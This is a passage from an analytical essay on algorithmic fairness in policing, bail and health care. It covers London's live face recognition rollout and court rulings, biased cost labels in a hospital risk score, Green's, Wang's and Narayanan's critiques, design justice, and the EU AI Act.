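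Shaun Thompson's case also shows the limits of such tests. Thompson is a Black community worker who volunteers with young people in areas affected by violence. In February 2024, near London Bridge, the system matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist because he was on bail on suspicion of seriously injuring Thompson. According to the judgment in Thompson's later legal challenge, *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), officers doubted the match but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. They threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Better software might have told the brothers apart, but the officers already suspected they had the wrong man and questioned him anyway.

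### The police case and the critics' case

Between the start of 2024 and April 2026, the Metropolitan Police made more than 2,100 arrests using live face recognition, and police charged or cautioned more than 1,400 people. About a quarter of the arrests were for violence against women and girls, and more than 100 of those arrested were sex offenders. In *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the force also claims that about 80 percent of Londoners support the technology.

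These results are substantial, and defenders can reasonably argue that a stop based on a specific match may be less arbitrary than one based on an officer's suspicion. But the figures don't show how many of these people officers would have found by other means, or what the same money and staff could have achieved in ordinary police work. Results also vary by place. In a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, police made 173 arrests as more than 470,000 people passed, or about one for every 2,700. Liang (2026) reported in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that Britain's rail police spent £320,000 scanning more than 500,000 faces and made no arrests directly from it.

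Critics object to the scanning itself. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, calls live face recognition "a mass surveillance tool" and says that most of the people it flagged were not wanted for arrest. Its director, Silkie Carlo, fears that cameras will discourage people from going to protests. Greater accuracy does not address this concern. Even if the software made no mistakes, police would still have scanned three million faces to make 962 arrests, and more reliable recognition would also make protesters easier to track.

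How much this matters depends on what people think they lose when a camera checks their face and deletes the data a moment later. Some would compare the check to an officer glancing at a crowd with a wanted poster in hand. Others would say that no officer can remember thousands of faces, and that the police could later change the watchlist or keep the data using the same cameras.

### The legal position in late 2026

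In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used face recognition unlawfully. The force's rules were not clear enough about who could be on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. The force had also breached its legal duty to promote equality by not doing enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex.

Thompson and Carlo sued London's police force in 2024. The force had already decided to review its policy, and it published a stricter version that September. It then paid Thompson a settlement over the original claim, and the two claimants challenged the new policy instead, arguing that it left officers too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. The High Court rejected the challenge on 21 April 2026. According to the court's *Press Summary* (2026), under the new policy police can use the system only at hotspots for crime or missing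 people, to protect major events and important sites, or when they have intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be in a particular place. Senior officers must also assess whether each deployment is proportionate, including its effect on protest.

The ruling was narrow, although the force announced it as a victory for public safety. The judges said they were not deciding whether face recognition was a good idea. The claimants accepted that police could use it in principle, and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or breached the equality duty. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

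Parliament has still not passed a law specifically to govern live face recognition, but the force decided to expand its use without waiting for one. In June 2026 it announced fixed cameras for the West End and Soho by the end of the year (SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026)), and in October it said permanent cameras would start scanning shoppers on Oxford Street in December. In November, CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Security* (2026), an article from a company that sells face recognition software, reported that the government thinks police should use live scanning only to find wanted criminals. The article points out that this would limit who is on the watchlist, but the cameras would still have to scan everyone who passed.

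### Did the tests lead to wider use?

The police began to use live face recognition more widely after it became more accurate and passed the laboratory's tests. The greater accuracy probably helped by reducing the number of false alerts officers had to check. At the old rate of one false alert per 1,000 faces, scanning three million people would have produced 3,000 false alerts, about three for every arrest. With ten false alerts instead, officers can scan far more people. The software might have made this possible even if nobody had compared its errors by ethnicity.

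It is harder to show that the fairness tests led to wider use. The police did rely on them. Computer Weekly reported that London's force and South Wales Police reaffirmed their commitment to the technology when the results came out, and London's force cited the tests again after its court victory. The tests may also have removed a legal obstacle. South Wales Police lost in court in 2020 partly because it had not done enough to check for bias, and by 2026 London's police had a laboratory report they could show a court. The claimants did not raise the equality duty that year, perhaps because of the report, though they may have thought their other argument was stronger.

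But London's force was already using live face recognition when it applied for the testing money, and the laboratory collected its data at working deployments. Other things also encouraged the expansion, including the Croydon trial and large funding commitments mentioned in IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation* (2026). The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, has also argued that policing will fail if it can't keep up with criminals' use of technology.

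A government *Summary* describes later bias tests of a different tool, which police use to search a national database for a face from, say, security camera footage. The government commissioned the tests in winter 2023 "alongside work to significantly increase" such searches, partly to guide its investment decisions. So officials were already working on the expansion when they ordered the tests, though a bad result could in principle have changed their plans.

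The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, which represents the elected officials who oversee police forces, said the laboratory had found "a concerning in-built bias". It added that the lack of evidence of harm in individual cases was due more to luck than design (DIGIT). Amsterdam gave up its model when it could not rule out discrimination, but the British government kept its plans for national face matching and looked to different software. In December 2025 the Home Office published tests of another algorithm, which it intended to use in a new national service.

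## When better design is enough, and what to do when it is not

Changing the software can be an adequate response to bias. The Home Office planned to do this for national face matching, but the best-documented example comes from American health care, where a score helps decide who gets extra nursing.

Large health systems run programmes for patients with complex needs, who get dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients. By industry estimates, such scores cover about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one of the most widely used scores, using records from 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3 percent and asked doctors to consider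 anyone in the top 45 percent.

At the automatic cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year as a stand-in for medical need, without using race. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Likely reasons include difficulty getting to a doctor, distrust of doctors and worse treatment by them.

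With E standing for an average, the researchers found:

E(cost | score, Black) ≈ E(cost | score, white)

E(conditions | score, Black) > E(conditions | score, white)

The score was therefore calibrated for the outcome its developers had chosen. An auditor who checked it against costs would have approved it.

The researchers then trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome to be predicted.

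| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs that the top 3% generated |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

The new label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group. The same study also found a larger rise, from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, in a simulation. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the last patients admitted from each group were equally ill. The result shows how large the original gap was, but no new label produced a rise that large. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that changing the prediction reduced bias by 84 percent, where bias means how much sicker Black patients were than white patients with the same score.

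The repaired model identifies fewer of the most expensive patients, so an insurer may save less. It may also miss people who rarely see a doctor, because a condition enters the records only after someone diagnoses it. But these drawbacks are modest, and the circumstances favoured the repair. The score allocated a benefit, so a patient who got a high score by mistake lost little. Hardly anyone disputed that the help should go to the sickest patients, and the hospital already had a better measure of sickness in its files.

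Bail is different in each respect. A high score can keep a defendant in jail, people disagree about what detention is for, and courts have no record of crimes that police never detected.

Successful repairs seem to be fairly rare. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) lists a few, such as changes to Facebook's advertising system and to a British police tool that had raised concerns about flagging too many people from poorer neighbourhoods, and credits them to public scrutiny and legal pressure. A company able to fix its label may have no reason to look for the fault until an outsider publishes it.

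### Green's three steps

Green calls his alternative "substantive algorithmic fairness". It starts with a suspected injustice and brings in the algorithm last.

Reformers first ask whether the differences in the data reflect a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, Green considers the usual fairness tests suitable. For pretrial detention, he answers yes to both. Black defendants' higher rearrest rates partly reflect segregation and poor schooling, and jail adds to that disadvantage. The answer to the first question is also yes for the health programme, so Green would not consider a better label enough, but his method gives a hospital no reason to keep the worse one.

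The second step is to choose reforms upstream and downstream of the decision. Upstream, Green suggests expanding education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which have reduced crime in the studies he cites, and decriminalising some behaviour. Downstream, courts could detain fewer people whatever their risk, offer support to those at high risk, and limit the damage detention does to someone's job or case. To choose among these, he follows the sociologist Erik Olin Wright in asking whether a reform is desirable, whether it would work, and whether it could be adopted.

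Reformers ask whether an algorithm would help only in the third step. Several states use software to clear criminal records faster. If Kentucky had cleared Ruth's old misdemeanor conviction, her score would have dropped from 13 to 11. A downstream rule against jailing people for shoplifting, which needs no software, would have helped her more.

This approach also avoids a legal problem. US courts would often reject separate cut-offs for Black and white defendants, but a state can build housing or stop detaining shoplifters without treating any defendant differently by race.

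Upstream reforms are slow and expensive, but a judge has to decide tonight whether to detain a man who may attack his former partner. Green says governments can respond to high risk without simply detaining people, and he cites support programmes that have lowered it. This is persuasive for many defendants, but he doesn't show that support would be enough for the most dangerous. He also admits that people who deny that a hierarchy exists will reject the first step of his method.

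Some evidence supports individual reforms. Green cites places that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanors and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. He gives no example of a government that has followed all three steps.

### Sunset clauses

Green suggested in 2020 that if places adopt an algorithm anyway, the law should make it expire. Under a sunset clause, officials could keep using a risk score only if they won fresh approval, based on an assessment of what the score had done. The tool's supporters would then have to gather support to keep it, instead of the usual situation in which opponents must gather enough support to abolish a tool that already has staff and a budget.

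Kentucky's 2011 law brought only a small, short-lived rise in releases. If the law had included a three-year clause, legislators would have had to look at that result in 2014 and decide whether to give judges stronger instructions or drop the score.

The results would depend on what the assessment measured. New Jersey's score ranked defendants well every year, so it would have been renewed every year if the review had measured accuracy. A stricter clause could require the jail population to be at least 10 percent below the earlier trend, and the state would have to pay for research to measure that. Legislators might still renew the tool out of habit, or let a useful one lapse because they were deadlocked over something else. Green proposes the idea in one sentence, without testing it. Amsterdam's pilot is the closest thing to a test, because the city had planned a point at which it had to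 review the results, and it then stopped the pilot.

### The case against a whole class of tools

In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers should bear the burden of proof before a tool is used. They define predictive optimisation as using machine learning to predict individuals' future outcomes and making decisions about those individuals based on the predictions. Admitting students to a college by their predicted first-year grades fits this definition, but using a model to choose promising high schools does not, because the model ranks schools rather than individuals. Kentucky's points table is a borderline case, since it is almost as simple as a rule written by hand.

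The researchers collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages. They picked eight with serious consequences and checked each against seven flaws.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | A student is likely to drop out because of a move to another city, so tutoring won't help |
| The recorded outcome differs from the real aim | An employer measures a flight attendant's performance by whether they stay a year |
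| The training data don't match the place of use | In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the data behind it |
| People's lives are hard to predict | A model with two facts about each defendant did about as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137 |
| Better engineering can't remove every difference between groups | Two groups have different base rates, so a calibrated score makes unequal errors |
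| People can't properly challenge the result | A defendant can't correct a mistake in the criminal history that COMPAS uses |
| People change their behaviour to suit the score | A proposed kidney score would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age |

They conclude that such tools are "presumptively illegitimate", and publish 27 questions that a developer should answer before using one.

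Wang and her co-authors argue that the tools fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency their makers promise, whereas Green, with his perfect score, grants that the engineers succeed and says injustice remains. Wang and her co-authors deliberately leave out objections to the criminal justice system as a whole, because they think the official who buys a tool can't do much about those. This makes their case easier to accept for someone who thinks detention is justified.

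The best evidence for outside testing comes from a hospital tool that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, claimed that a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it 76 to 83 percent of the time. Hundreds of hospitals installed it. In 2021 independent researchers found that the figure was 63 percent, and Epic later stopped selling the same version to every hospital. If Epic had been required to prove the tool's accuracy, the hospitals might have learned about the lower figure before they bought it.

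The evidence for the general claim is thinner. In the summary of the eight tools, 34 of the 56 entries rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues fairly blame secretive companies for much of this, but missing evidence doesn't show that a tool is flawed. Changing the cost label that researchers found in Optum's health score, one of the eight tools, fixed much of one flaw, so better design can reduce at least some of the seven flaws.

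The main drawback of their proposal is delay. A developer who must show that a loan model leads to good decisions may have to wait years to see who repays, and a useful tool would go unused in the meantime. Most of the seven flaws also affect human decisions. Judges, too, predict badly and learn from arrests rather than crimes. Wang and her co-authors accept that a flawed tool may be legitimate if every alternative would do serious harm, so someone must examine the alternatives before the presumption can settle a case.

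One proposal is for agencies to go back to simple categories, which are often nearly as accurate as machine learning and let officials balance several aims. Another is for universities or research funders to draw lots among qualified applicants. The lottery proposal does not extend to bail, where people have a stronger claim to equal treatment.

### Designing the whole bureaucracy

Narayanan, one of Wang's co-authors, now thinks that "Is this algorithm fair?" is the wrong question, because fairness is a property of the organisation that makes the decision. He calls the fairness fix for hiring software "a bandage for a bandage". Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let outsiders test whether the products can identify good workers. Journalists found that one video-interview program gave the same candidate a much higher score after they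 digitally added a bookshelf to the background. Such a program would not be a sensible way to choose staff even if it scored men and women equally.

He proposes that researchers study and design "algorithmic bureaucracies", meaning the officials, rules and software together. This involves work at three levels.

The first is goals. The political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1959 that officials usually discover what they value by choosing between actual policies, rather than by agreeing on values first and then looking for a policy to match. But a machine-learning model needs its goal in advance, so whoever writes the code may end up deciding it. Narayanan thinks this has happened with organ transplants, where algorithms have favoured the total benefit from each organ over other ideas about who deserves one, with little public debate.

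On policy, he wants more effort to go into questions such as where to set the cut-off, which a fairness test does not address. He cites a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. Respondents considered even short spells in jail so bad that Stevenson and Mayson concluded that no existing risk score can identify anyone dangerous enough to justify detention. This follows from the rule that detention is worthwhile only when r × b ≥ c. If people thought a month in jail was as bad as being robbed, b and c would be equal, and a court could justify a month's detention only for someone certain to commit a robbery. The answers depend on what people imagine jail to be like, and a different survey might produce a different cut-off.

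The third level is the official who deals with the person. Narayanan cites research on why Kentucky's score benefited white defendants more than Black ones. After the state adopted the score, judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient, while judges in racially mixed urban areas changed less. Within each county, release rates rose by similar amounts for both groups. Retraining the model could not have closed the statewide gap, but the state could have worked with the urban judges.

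This is the best argument for Narayanan's approach, since only a study of the whole system could have found where the problem was. But the approach is still more a research programme than a policy, and it needs data on judges and caseworkers that agencies may not want to collect. Narayanan also warns that cost-benefit analysis has long been used to fight regulation, because costs are easier to count than benefits. A critic like Green could add that a bureaucracy built to detain people will still detain them, however well it is designed. Narayanan leaves that dispute to democratic politics, where he thinks the fairness movement has done too little to change public opinion.

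### Design justice

Advocates of design justice want the people a system affects to lead its design. Sasha Costanza-Chock's 2020 book *Design Justice*, the best-known statement of the idea, begins with airport body scanners. An officer selects "male" or "female", and the machine flags bodies that don't fit the expected shape, so trans passengers, including Costanza-Chock, face extra searches. A design team that included trans people would probably have anticipated this problem.

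*Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), a review for the Alan Turing Institute, makes participation one of six priorities for the wider field of data justice. The review criticises earlier work on data ethics for seeking technical solutions and neglecting the social structures behind the harm.

Participation takes time and money, which reduces the savings that agencies hope to get from automation. It is also hard to say who speaks for a community. A high-crime neighbourhood contains defendants, victims and people who have been both, and they may want different things from a bail court. Even researchers who favour wide participation don't always achieve it, and Leslie and his co-authors say work on data justice has drawn too heavily on Western perspectives.

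According to Green, Costanza-Chock concedes that discrimination law makes it "highly unlikely that an algorithmic justice approach will advance", because such an approach would treat groups differently to correct for past injustice.

In Amsterdam, a council of benefit recipients with no power to decide advised the city to end the welfare model, but the developers removed age from the inputs and continued. In New Jersey, defence lawyers and advocacy groups sat on the committee that wrote the bail proposals, and the jail population fell sharply. This is only one success, and prosecutors also sat on the committee, so it can't show that participation caused the fall. But it suggests that people have more influence when they join before anyone has chosen the tool.

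### Refusing to build

Sometimes the people consulted will reject a tool. Oregon dropped a tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate, after reports of racial bias in a similar tool in Pennsylvania. Those responsible for allocating kidneys rejected the proposed score partly because it would have given patients a reason to neglect their health. Individual engineers can also refuse to work on a tool, and Green wants computer science courses to teach students that they have this choice.

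Refusal costs little money, but it gives up whatever the tool would have improved. Its opponents point out that it also leaves existing human bias in place. The hospital study partly supports them. Doctors made the final choice of patients for the nursing programme, and 19.2 percent of those enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have produced 18.3 percent, so the doctors had corrected very little of the bias. Giving the places to the patients whom the relabelled model ranked highest would have produced 29.2 percent, a much larger improvement than the doctors' judgement achieved.

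Green replies that a state doesn't have to choose between a biased tool and biased people, because it can change the decision itself. Illinois did so when it abolished money bail and limited the charges for which judges can detain people. Green's reply works when such a reform is likely to pass. If Amsterdam turns down a model and then does nothing about its caseworkers, women and Dutch nationals will continue to face more needless investigations. People who refuse a tool should therefore explain what will happen instead, just as Wang's group thinks developers should provide evidence that the tool works.

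The case for refusing to use a flawed score is stronger when the score helps impose a burden than when it helps provide a benefit. If a hospital rejects the score, some sick people may go without a nurse's help. Rejecting one in court avoids giving judges another reason to jail someone, though it also removes a possible reason to release someone.

### Laws on design and laws on use

Unlike one city's refusal, a law can bind other cities. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates how developers build some systems and what anyone may use them for.

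The design rules cover "high-risk" systems, which include tools that help decide who gets welfare benefits and many that help police assess whether someone will commit a crime. Developers must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, check them for biases that could lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct those biases. Under strict safeguards, they may process sensitive information such as ethnicity when they can't detect bias without it. The city of Amsterdam did much of this voluntarily.

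The rules on use include outright bans. Nobody may use AI to predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, that a person will commit a crime, however accurate the prediction. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or a suspect in certain serious crimes, and they normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. London's low rate of false alerts would not exempt its police from such a rule.

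The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to follow in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and welfare. In December 2026, therefore, a European police force must obey the ban on crime prediction, but the developer of a permitted risk score does not yet have to meet the Act's requirements on data and bias. Data protection and discrimination law still applies.

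Rules on design are easier for companies to accept because companies can comply and keep selling. Green objected to the Act's first draft and several American bills for treating bias as a statistical property of software. Legislators later added the ban on crime prediction, but the word "solely" makes it narrow. It does not cover tools that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime, so a bail score built from charges and convictions and read out to a judge could well be lawful. Kentucky's table, which an official can add up by hand, might not count as AI.

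A wider ban would prohibit more harmful tools but also more useful ones, and a police force that has made hundreds of arrests with a system will want to know what replaces it. A middle course is to regulate the conditions of use. When the high-risk duties begin, public bodies will have to assess the effect on people's rights before they first use most of these systems. This resembles the impact assessment that Green wanted, but it has no sunset clause, so a poor result would not automatically end the tool's use.

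It is too early to say whether any of this works. Narayanan credits the Act with a comprehensive approach to accountability, but thinks companies may respond with "compliance theater". The bans are the only part of the Act with a track record, and it is less than two years long.
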